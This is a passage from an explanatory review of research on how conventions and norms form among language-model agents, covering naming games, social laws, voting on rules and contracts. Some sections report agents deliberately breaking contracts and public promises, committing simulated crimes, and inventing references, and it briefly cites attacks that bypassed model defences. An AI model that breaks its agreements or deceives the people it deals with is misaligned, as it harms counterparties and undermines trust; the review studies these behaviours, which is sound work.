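| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
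| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters in this test, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even without committed agents. Everyone choosing Q is an equilibrium under the game's payoffs, but the agents sometimes switched anyway, as players do in Young's model of rare mistakes. Their mistakes were lopsided, since groups that agreed on M stayed with it.

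In the human experiments, a committed minority succeeded once it made up between 21% and 25% of the group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared this range with results from smaller open-weight models, again in groups of 24 with ten names. Nine of the models both formed conventions and were tested with committed minorities. A minority of 20% was enough for two of them, 30% for another two and 40% for three. For the remaining two, even 40% was not enough. The study tried only a few minority sizes, so the true threshold for a model listed at 30% may be within the human range. But the results vary so much between models that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% is little evidence that it resembles people.

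Details that should not matter also affected whether a convention formed. Groups running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, formed one in 90% of runs when the instructions described each agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when the same description appeared as a table. Groups running on the smallest version of Llama 3.1 never formed one under the standard instructions, but always did when the persona was self-interested. Even so, ten of the twelve models in the benchmark formed conventions under the standard instructions, and Bin Tareaf rates this as the benchmark's only finding that is robust to such changes.

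### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, accept that the groups converge but doubt that the models work out the convention themselves. The models' training data probably includes much of the large published literature on coordination games, so an agent might recognise the game and reproduce the outcome described there. Researchers call it data leakage when a test measures what a model remembers from its training data instead of what it can do.

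Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by giving the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembles any theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge globally. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They did less well on the question about global convergence, though many still predicted it. Ashery and colleagues had replaced the letters with nonsense strings in some runs, but this would not hide such a familiar structure.

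Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program makes agreement almost automatic by cutting an agent's list of words to the one that last succeeded. According to the original paper, such a rule is part of the simple mathematical model used for comparison, while the language-model agents received a record of their last five encounters and chose from the full list.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiments, defend the rule as standard in naming games. They add that agreement within pairs doesn't explain agreement across a group. Suppose A and B first match on Q while C and D match on M. If all four keep choosing what worked, as the models recommend when asked, A and C will fail to match every time they meet.

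They also asked the models whether the game involved a single partner or a whole population. Every model answered every time that it involved two players. A model that takes the game to be between two players is unlikely to be acting out what it has read about populations. Nothing in the published research indicates whether Q or M should win, or why different models should favour different names. If the agents had been following a script in which groups keep their conventions, Llama 3.1 groups would not have abandoned Q.

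This is a good answer to the claim that models replay a known ending, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that they learned how to play coordination games from human writing. A model could easily have picked up the simple habit of repeating what worked and otherwise copying the partner in training, and in the example above this habit was enough to bring four agents close to agreement. But people learn how to coordinate from others too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium in such games. Even if the models learned their way of coordinating rather than inventing it, the shared name is still an unchosen convention (whether it is also a norm is a separate question), because each agent uses it as a result of what its partners did.

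### Telling memory from adaptation

Giving agents points for choosing different names would be one way to separate the two explanations. Agents following a remembered script would still converge on the same name, while agents responding to the payoffs would not.

Bin Tareaf applied this method to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down low offers. In the altered version, a player who rejected got 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason at length rejected offers below 40 and accepted those above. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to how people play the ordinary game. Flint Ashery and colleagues report something similar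 from informal tests in 2024, in which most models gave published research as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. Leakage is therefore a problem for some games, but less of a problem for the naming game, because no published result establishes which name is correct.

Another approach is to remove cues that the agents share. Bin Tareaf's program at first showed every agent the names in the same order, and conventions formed very quickly. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth succeeded in two runs out of three and took far longer. The shared order had therefore hidden the negotiation that agents otherwise needed. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the letters before every choice.

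Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by results from a game that no model could have read about, though they admit that such a game is hard to invent. They also suggest looking inside the models for signs that they recognize the game.

In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the original experimenters and a fourth researcher measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible record of up to five encounters. An encounter can go four ways, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible records. They stored these probabilities, then simulated groups whose agents looked them up to choose a word.

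An agent that only looks up a probability cannot remember an article about naming games or anticipate how the group will end up. Yet the simulated groups behaved very much like groups in which the program consulted the model at each step. The group's agreement must therefore come from how individual agents respond to short histories. The stored responses may still reflect the model's training data, so this evidence counts against a script for the whole group but not against the weaker claim.

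### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues also used the stored probabilities to simulate much larger groups than would have been practical with live models. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words sensitive to social bias, such as "her" and "his". For each model and pair, one word became the convention more often as the group grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose that word.

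GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and nearly all groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

A group's choice was hard to predict from a single agent's preference. Interaction often strengthened that preference, but it could also reverse it or create one where none existed. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Single agents from all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups of 24 mostly chose "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

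Luck matters less in a large group. If three agents start with a few chance matches on one word, those matches may fill all their records. Among 10,000 agents, chance matches on the two words almost cancel out, and any small asymmetry in how agents respond decides the result. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation similar to the replicator equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose record is k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. Then

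**dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).**

The first term covers agents that had record k and have just played again, and the sum covers all encounters that leave an agent with record k. The shares stop changing when every record contains only one word. For most models and pairs, either the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or both words are stable but the group's starting point leads to the favoured one.

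In a few cases, the group settles on neither word. Large Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on "less" or "more", because agreement on either word was unstable. They also failed to agree on "old" or "young".

These results complicate the idea that conventions are arbitrary. Either word would have served a group equally well, but O'Connor measures arbitrariness by how likely an outcome was to emerge, and by that measure a large enough group's choice is hardly arbitrary. To predict that choice, we need to know which model the agents run on.

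### Networks and memory

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities but placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks. When each agent had only four neighbours, agreement usually took longer, up to twelve times as long. Centola and Baronchelli's ring of human players never agreed on a single name, but they had only 25 rounds, while the simulations could run for 100,000 population rounds.

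The network changed which word the agents agreed on in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, they chose "she" over "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in every larger group. When each agent had four neighbours, they mostly chose "he", and did so in every group of 100,000.

A sparse network could also produce agreement where free mixing had failed. Llama 3.1 agents with four fixed neighbours always agreed on either "old" or "young". When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the groups again failed to agree, so the agents needed fixed neighbours to reach agreement.

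A committed minority could be much smaller and still overturn a convention if its members were well connected. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had the fewest connections. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed groups, even when the minority's positions were random. With Phi-4, the median share needed to replace a favoured word fell from 29% in a fully mixed group to 13% when each agent had four neighbours. Llama 3.1's favoured words, however, became harder to replace. Estimates from fully mixed groups may therefore overstate how stable a convention is.

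The effect of memory depends on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. Each agent had three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten encounters. Some networks were well connected throughout, while others contained clusters with few links between them.

| Network | Memory | Matches at the end | Encounters before settling |
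|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Well connected | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory made groups on well-connected networks settle more slowly, probably because agents held on to outdated evidence. On clustered networks it made groups settle much sooner, but different clusters usually settled on different names. Agents that linked clusters had the lowest success rates because their neighbours used conflicting names. An observer who looked only at how often pairs matched could easily miss that the group was divided.

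Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two rules. Under the first, an agent expects its partners to do what they have done recently and chooses the best response to that. Under the second, it repeats whatever has earned it the most. The first rule fitted the choices better, which makes the agents similar to the players in Young's model.

A model's randomness setting can affect how a group reaches agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified game in which a listener decided whether to accept a speaker's word. More random answers slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents. At the lowest setting, Phi-3 agents often failed to recognise words they already knew, so they kept collecting new ones instead of settling on one.

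Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may have different thresholds and favour different words. The experiments give stronger evidence that the measured figures vary with the model, the words and the network than they give for any particular figure.

### A forum for agents

Outside the laboratory, agents may have no reason to match one another. Moltbook is a public forum where AI agents write posts, comment and vote. It had about 2.6 million registered agents by February 2026. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied whether taking part made the agents more alike, as living in a community often does to people.

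Researchers measured how similar posts on the agents' forum were, using software that represents the meaning of a post as a list of numbers. The average content of the forum soon became stable from day to day, but individual posts remained as varied as before. Agents kept introducing new phrases and dropping old ones. Agents that had written at least ten posts were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.

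Li and colleagues then looked for signs that agents influenced one another. To test the effect of votes, they divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block was closer in meaning to the most popular posts than to the least popular. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes. To test the effect of commenting, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

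No lasting leaders emerged either. A few agents attracted much more attention than the rest on any given day, but they were different agents on different days. When the researchers asked on the forum who the influential users were, the replies were inconsistent, and some of the references were made up.

The study is good evidence that contact alone did not make these agents more alike. It is weaker evidence that they had no conventions, because a shared tag or greeting would hardly affect the average meaning of a post. The researchers analysed what agents wrote, which doesn't show whether an agent had seen the votes on its earlier posts before it wrote again. In the naming game, each agent sees its recent results before every choice and loses points if it fails to match. A forum post can succeed without matching anything, but agents that share a workspace have more need to coordinate. In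 2026, observers reported that deployed agents had developed shared labels and ways of claiming resources without being prompted.

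## Norms designed for artificial agents and norms they choose themselves

An engineer who wants agents to coordinate can write a rule into them before they start work, or let them propose rules and choose one themselves. She doesn't have to wait for a convention to emerge among them.

### Traffic laws for robots

In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No single programmer could plan for every encounter between the robots, and robots that negotiated each time would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that designers instead agree in advance on "social laws", constraints that stop agents from getting in one another's way but leave each agent free enough to reach its goals.

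Their main example is a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. In each unit of time, a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. Two robots on the same square have collided. If the robots can't sense one another, one safe law is to send them all around a single loop that visits every square. On a 4 × 4 grid, the robots follow these numbers in order and go from 16 back to 1:

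| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 4** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| **Row 2** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| **Row 1** | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Robots that start on different squares never collide, because they all advance one square at a time. But a robot on square 7 has to take 15 steps to reach square 6, right next to it. On a 100 × 100 grid, reaching an adjacent square can take 9,999 steps.

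Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can follow a more flexible law. If each robot must give way to any robot coming from its right, four robots that reach a crossing from four directions will each wait for another and never move. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a network of one-way streets instead. Robots move right along odd-numbered rows and left along even-numbered ones, and down odd-numbered columns and up even-numbered ones. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. Further rules cover the blocks between the streets.

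Each robot can now plan its own route. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps, where *n* is the width of the grid. A journey of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

### How hard it is to find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz also studied whether a computer could find such laws. In their general model, a law lists the conditions under which each action is forbidden. A law is useful if an agent can get from any important state to any other important state by legal actions, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The law must therefore forbid enough to keep agents from blocking each other without forbidding the actions they need, as a ban on all movement would.

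They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a search for a law. Suppose we want to make two statements true, "*x* or *y*" and "not-*x* or *y*". We can design an agent that must get from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3:

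1. To leave state 1, it can use action *x* or action *y*.
2. To leave state 2, it can use action not-*x* or action *y*.
3. Each action works only if the law forbids its opposite.

A law that forbids not-*y* lets the agent use *y* both times, which corresponds to making *y* true in the puzzle. Forbidding both *x* and not-*x* doesn't help, because the agent could then use neither. A fast method for finding useful laws would therefore also quickly solve these puzzles, which are known to be NP-complete when each statement has three terms.

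Designers need to find a law only once, and many real systems have a structure that makes the search easier. For example, a robot's state may consist of separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm. If only a few laws affect each part, a computer can find a useful law in polynomial time.

There may also be several useful laws to choose from. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose choosing between them by how minimal and how simple they are. These criteria won't always leave the designer with a single best law. For example, the loop on the 4 × 4 grid would work equally well in the opposite direction.

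### Agents that learn who has right of way

In *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Walker and Wooldridge took the other approach and let agents reach a convention by observing one another. They placed 100 agents on a 15 × 15 grid with 50 items of food. Agents could attack one another for food, which harmed both sides, so the group needed a rule about who had priority. Each agent started with one of four rules, chosen at random: give priority to agents on its right, on its left, above it or below it. It then switched whenever it had seen another rule more often than its own.

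The researchers compared four versions of this method, running each 80 times for about 300 interactions per agent:

| What the agent relies on | Agents sharing the commonest rule at the end | Most switches by any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it has seen | 75% | 9 |
| What it has seen since it last switched | 82% | 20 |
| Its own memories and those of nearby agents of its type | 76% | 57 |
| Its own memories and reports from nearby agents that have seen one rule clearly winning | 99% | 26 |

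Changing rules is often expensive, as when a company replaces its computer systems, so Walker and Wooldridge also tried making agents more reluctant to switch. When agents used the method in the last row but waited until they had seen another rule more than twice as often as their own, agreement fell to 80%, but no agent switched more than four times. The researchers thought this was perhaps the best compromise.

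No one chooses the resulting convention, since no agent compares the four rules on the group's behalf. Walker and Wooldridge favour this approach for systems whose membership or goals may change after the designers have finished. But a designed law works from the first step, whereas with three of the four methods about a fifth or a quarter of the agents were still using a different rule at the end. This may be partly because newcomers with randomly chosen rules kept replacing agents that had died.

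### Published principles and shared protocols

Companies that develop language models also write rules in advance. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and train a model to follow them. The developers can compare drafts before they adopt one, so the principles are deliberately selected, but most are not conventions. A principle against helping people build bombs, for example, has no equally good alternative, and a developer would keep it even if its competitors dropped theirs. A principle about which date format to use would be closer to a convention.

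Training a model on principles also gives less assurance than programming a robot. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites tests in which attackers got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them over 90% of the time. One company's principles also offer little protection to other companies whose agents deal with its model.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose a shared protocol called CoordX, which two of them designed. Agents sign each action and add it to a common record, and every company keeps a copy. A short shared document specifies which entries are valid. Each party checks the entries itself, so nobody has to trust a central referee. The record's format is a good example of a deliberately selected convention, because many formats would work, but a company has reason to use the one its partners use.

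### Is a designer's rule a convention of the agents?

The companies that adopt a protocol have a convention, but it is less clear that their agents do. Someone might argue as follows about robots whose programs make them keep right:

1. A group has a convention only if its members conform largely because the others do.
2. These robots would keep right whatever the others did.
3. Therefore, keeping right is not a convention of the robots.

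This seems correct if the robots' programs are fixed. The convention is then among the programmers, each of whom writes the rule because the others do. But programmers may not always comply. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumed obedience, but that some laws may be irrational to obey when each agent has a different designer. For example, a programmer might gain by letting a robot stay too long at a shared charging point, though none would gain by sending one into oncoming traffic.

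However, the argument depends on how the robots respond to one another, not on who chose the rule. Parliament chose the side of the road for Swedish drivers, but keeping right was still their convention because each driver did it expecting the others to. A designer's rule can become a convention among artificial agents in the same way. We could test whether it has by moving an agent into a group that keeps left. A robot with a fixed program would keep right and crash, while one of Walker and Wooldridge's agents would switch after seeing others keep left often enough.

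Millikan would reject the first premise. On her account, a pattern is conventional as long as people reproduce it partly because of precedent. So if programmers copy the keep-right rule from older robots because it is the usual one, the robots' behaviour is conventional, even though no robot responds to the precedent.

### Agents that infer a rule

An agent can also work out which of several possible rules its neighbours follow. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) assume from the start that the others share some set of rules. They live in a simulated world with apple trees, a river that gets polluted, and a territory for each agent. Possible rules include a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, and a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

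The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the group bans taking apples from another agent's territory. It expects agents to walk past such apples 90% of the time if the ban exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent walk past, the odds in favour of the ban triple, so its belief rises to 14%, 32%, 59% and 81%. If it then sees an agent take an apple, its belief falls to 38%.

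The newcomer doesn't need to be certain before it complies. In Oldenburg and Tan's model,

**value of an action = its ordinary reward − (belief in the rule × cost of breaking it).**

If an apple is worth 1 and breaking the rule subtracts 2, the newcomer leaves the apple alone whenever it believes the rule is more than 50% likely to exist. In this example, it starts to comply after seeing three agents walk past the apple, and stops after seeing one agent take an apple.

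In the experiments, groups kept their rules even as newcomers replaced experienced agents that had died. Groups whose members began with different beliefs also came to share a set of rules. The agents needed far less experience than agents that learn norms by being punished, although the researchers had given them a list of possible rules and a built-in aversion to breaking any rule they believed in.

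These agents represent alternative rules, but they try to discover which one the group already has rather than consider which would be best and deliberately select it. They could create a rule by mistake. If a few agents happened to walk past some apples, others might infer a ban and obey it, and their obedience would then be evidence for the ban.

### Voting on how much to fish

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let language-model agents choose their own rule for a shared fishery. Nobody told the agents how their catches would affect the stock. In each round they did the following:

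1. Each agent decided how hard to fish.
2. Each agent could pay to punish another.
3. The agents learned how some of the others had fared, so they could imitate the successful ones.
4. Each agent proposed a rule in a sentence or so, and the group voted. The winning rule applied in the next round.

A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. To see which steps mattered, the researchers removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups that could only imitate lasted 18. Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 27 rounds, or 38 if their members started with selfish attitudes. Imitation may have harmed selfish groups because the agents that looked most successful were often the ones overfishing.

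The benefit of voting varied between models. Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 17 rounds on GPT-4o and an average of 32 on the other two models in this test.

The study doesn't report how often agents obeyed the rules they had chosen. The agents judged violations for themselves, and many of the rules were too vague for anyone else to check exactly. Longer survival suggests that the rules influenced the agents, but a proposal could also help by drawing attention to the state of the fishery, even if no agent treated it as binding.

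### Laws that agents write

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had agents write their rules as short computer programs, which made the rules precise. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round. After discussion, an agent could propose a law, such as a limit on catches or a transfer of savings. Software tested the proposal and showed voters what it would do. If a majority approved, the law took effect and stayed in force.

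When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% if the agents could make laws. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes, so it could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the lake eventually produced only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents, and making laws hardly helped.

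A group in that position could survive by removing one member early. Agents often proposed this, but across all versions of the game only 1.6% of the proposals that named a victim passed. Rehm then asked agents to vote repeatedly on variants of one law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would immediately remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Giving voters the full program didn't eliminate the difference, although most of them described the removal in their own words. Agents can therefore understand a rule and still be influenced by how it is presented when they vote.

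Rehm's experiment can't show whether agents obey laws they have chosen, because the software carries the laws out. An agent under a catch limit, for example, can't exceed it.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compares rules that agents choose themselves with rules designed for them. Some groups of six agents proposed and voted on rules every ten turns. Other groups were given rules by a search program, which had varied sets of rules and kept those that produced the best results. Compliance was voluntary. In one game, agents could put tokens into a shared pool that grew by half before everyone received an equal share. On a measure of how well the group did, with a maximum of about 0.60, groups that were given rules scored 0.47 and groups that chose their own scored 0.38.

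The imposed rules told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. None of 30 self-governing groups proposed paying to punish, though only a third of them were playing the game with the shared pool. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. One rule set a 5% penalty for low contributions, but applying it was voluntary. People in the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues did best when they discussed the problem and adopted fines.

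When the researchers made the pool shrink by a quarter instead of growing, agents under the imposed rules kept contributing everything and did worse than self-governing groups, scoring 0.48 against 0.54. The researchers hadn't rerun the search for the new game, so this mainly shows the danger of keeping a rule fixed when circumstances change. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them.

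Agents can also choose between ready-made institutions. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Models trained to reason at length tended to choose the group without punishment and exploit it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

### A town with a constitution

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents more time and freedom. They ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The researchers wrote a constitution, which the agents could amend, and a proposal passed if 70% of the voters at the town hall approved. Agents could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. They could report crimes at a police station, but as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, the reports had no effect and nobody punished offenders.

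The outcomes differed greatly between towns. In the town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and there were no recorded crimes, according to Gizmodo. The town's 58 proposals received 98% approval, according to Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society*. The agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town committed about 180 crimes and all died within four days, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. All the agents in the Gemini 3 Flash town survived, but there were 683 crimes, according to Riethmüller in *Research simulation*.

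The Claude town's record is weak evidence that its agents obeyed laws without enforcement, because agents with no inclination to steal or fight would have produced the same record without any laws. Laws that required something the agents wouldn't otherwise have done, such as paying a tax, would be a better test. Each model also had only one town to itself, so another run could have turned out differently.

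### Contracts and mediators

A group can also change the incentives so that each agent does best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six language models in four games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the shared food example.

Suppose the two diners sign a contract under which anyone who grabs must give 2 points to a partner who takes a fair share. If the partner takes a fair share, grabbing now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while taking a fair share earns 2. If the partner grabs, taking a fair share now earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while grabbing earns 1. Each diner therefore does better by taking a fair share, whatever the other does.

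In one version of CoopEval, every agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect if they all accepted it. In another, they chose a mediator, a program with a published plan that plays for any agent that delegates to it. For example, a mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. In the other versions, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, or with new partners whose past actions they could see.

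The researchers scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also simulated users gradually switching to the more successful models.

| Arrangement | Average score | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent actions | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their recent actions and those of their past partners | 0.23 | – |
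| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation if the agents expect enough further rounds, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may be easier to understand than a partner's history. The agents that saw those histories also had no way to agree on how to judge them. For instance, if an agent defected to punish a defector, others could have read this as selfishness.

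Contracts and mediators may also have done well because the agents proposed and voted on them. CoopEval's main comparison can't separate the effect of choosing a contract from the effect of having one. Researchers could separate the two by letting a computer decide at random whether to count the agents' votes, as Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman did with people.

### Do agents keep their agreements?

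CoopEval enforces contracts automatically, so an agent that signs one can't refuse to pay. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents acting as customers and suppliers could break their contracts, and often did. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a program designed to contract rationally, but they did so by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games.

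Agents kept breaking the contracts even when their chance of being able to comply rose from 55% to 95%, so difficulty alone does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) similarly finds that leading models readily break public promises when they benefit from doing so.

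This is the most direct evidence on whether agents obey rules they have agreed to, and it is discouraging. But a contract between a buyer and a seller differs from a rule a whole group voted for. Researchers also often tell agents in these games to pursue their own interests. People, too, break agreements that nobody enforces, though the groups that Ostrom and colleagues studied did much better after talking, even without fines.

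### Agreement among agents that already have a language

According to the regress argument, people cannot have created the first language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree. Language-model agents learn human languages in training, so they don't face this problem. Rehm's agents, for example, could debate and pass a law in their first round. The argument still applies to the history of those languages, whose conventions people mostly developed without choosing them.

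Sharing a language doesn't guarantee that agents will use it to choose their conventions. The agents in the naming games could have agreed on a letter in one sentence, but the program didn't let them talk to each other, so they reached a convention without deliberately choosing it. If agents from different companies can talk to each other, they could use plain English to agree on a more efficient protocol.

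Voting leads to a similar regress. A group that decides by majority vote must already accept majority rule, and if it votes on whether to accept that rule, it needs a rule for counting those votes too. In these experiments, the researchers supplied the rule. Rehm's agents needed a simple majority, and the agents in Emergence World needed 70%. Agents without such a rule could first look for a proposal that everyone accepts, since they already know what "I accept" means. If one of them refused, they would probably fall back on majority voting, a human custom they know from their training data.

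## Whether regularities among machines are norms

Agents in the naming games settled on shared names, and agents in simulated fisheries voted for limits on their catches. Deciding whether either group had a norm requires a definition that applies to machines. Anagnou and Salge propose one that makes no assumptions about an agent's psychology. They start from Westra and Andrews's definition of a norm as a socially maintained pattern of conformity, and add that the pattern must be one of several that similar groups could have reached.

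They also divide social maintenance into three conditions that an observer can check:

- **Interaction.** The agents' actions can affect one another, in both directions.
- **A stake.** Each agent acts as if it cares about something, so its behaviour changes when others affect or threaten that thing.
- **Means.** The agents can affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment.

### Three tests

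Researchers could apply the definition to any group of agents as follows:

1. **Check that behaviour converges.** If the agents remain as different as they were at the start, there is no regularity to explain.
2. **Remove the agents' power over one another's stakes.** For example, let agents go on fining one another but make the fines cost nothing. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, the researchers must find out whether the same group maintained it earlier, because people often keep following a norm after enforcement stops.
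3. **Run the system again many times.** If groups that start in similar conditions end up with different regularities, the regularity is a norm.

When the surroundings alone produce a regularity, Anagnou and Salge call it environmental scaffolding. Examples include animals drinking at the only waterhole and agents that each learn the same best response to a fixed environment without affecting one another. In social scaffolding, the agents do influence one another, but their situation always leads them to the same outcome.

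| Regularity | Does behaviour converge? | Does it depend on power over others' stakes? | Do outcomes differ between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals drink at one water source | Yes | No | No |
| Trading firms race for speed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pricing algorithms keep prices high | Yes | In doubt | Yes |
| 24 agents agree on a name | Yes | Probably | Yes, to some extent |
| Thousands of agents agree on a name | Yes | Probably | Usually not |

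### A race with only one outcome

The race for speed among trading firms passes the first two tests because only competition keeps it going. It fails the third because every market with the same rules develops the same race, limited only by technology and, ultimately, the speed of light.

This happens because exchanges have a rule of processing orders one at a time as they arrive, so a firm wins by being a fraction of a millisecond ahead. Cramton, Budish and Shim propose in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in a single-price auction. Firms would then compete mainly on price, because a tiny lead would rarely matter.

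If firms could penalise any rival that invested in speed, slower trading might become a second equilibrium, just as sanctions for grabbing create a second equilibrium in the shared food example. A speed limit that firms enforced this way could be a norm.

### Names in small and large groups

Anagnou and Salge count the shared name in a group of 24 agents as a norm. The agents converge, each agent's score depends on its partners' choices, and groups sometimes settle on different names. The third condition holds only weakly, because models favour some names. In the larger groups that Flint and colleagues simulated, every group that reached agreement settled on the favoured word. The same tendency to match partners therefore produces a norm in a small group but social scaffolding in a very large one.

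Group size may have a different effect when agents respond to the opinion of the whole group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports results for three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the pull of the majority was as strong or slightly stronger, while the agents' built-in preference for one opinion tended to be weaker. A large group may therefore keep whichever opinion has an early majority, even if its members would otherwise prefer the other.

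The naming-game experiments also did not include the second test, which would require researchers to stop awarding points for matching and see whether the agents still converged. They might, because language models often copy other participants even when they gain nothing by it.

### Conformity to lines of text

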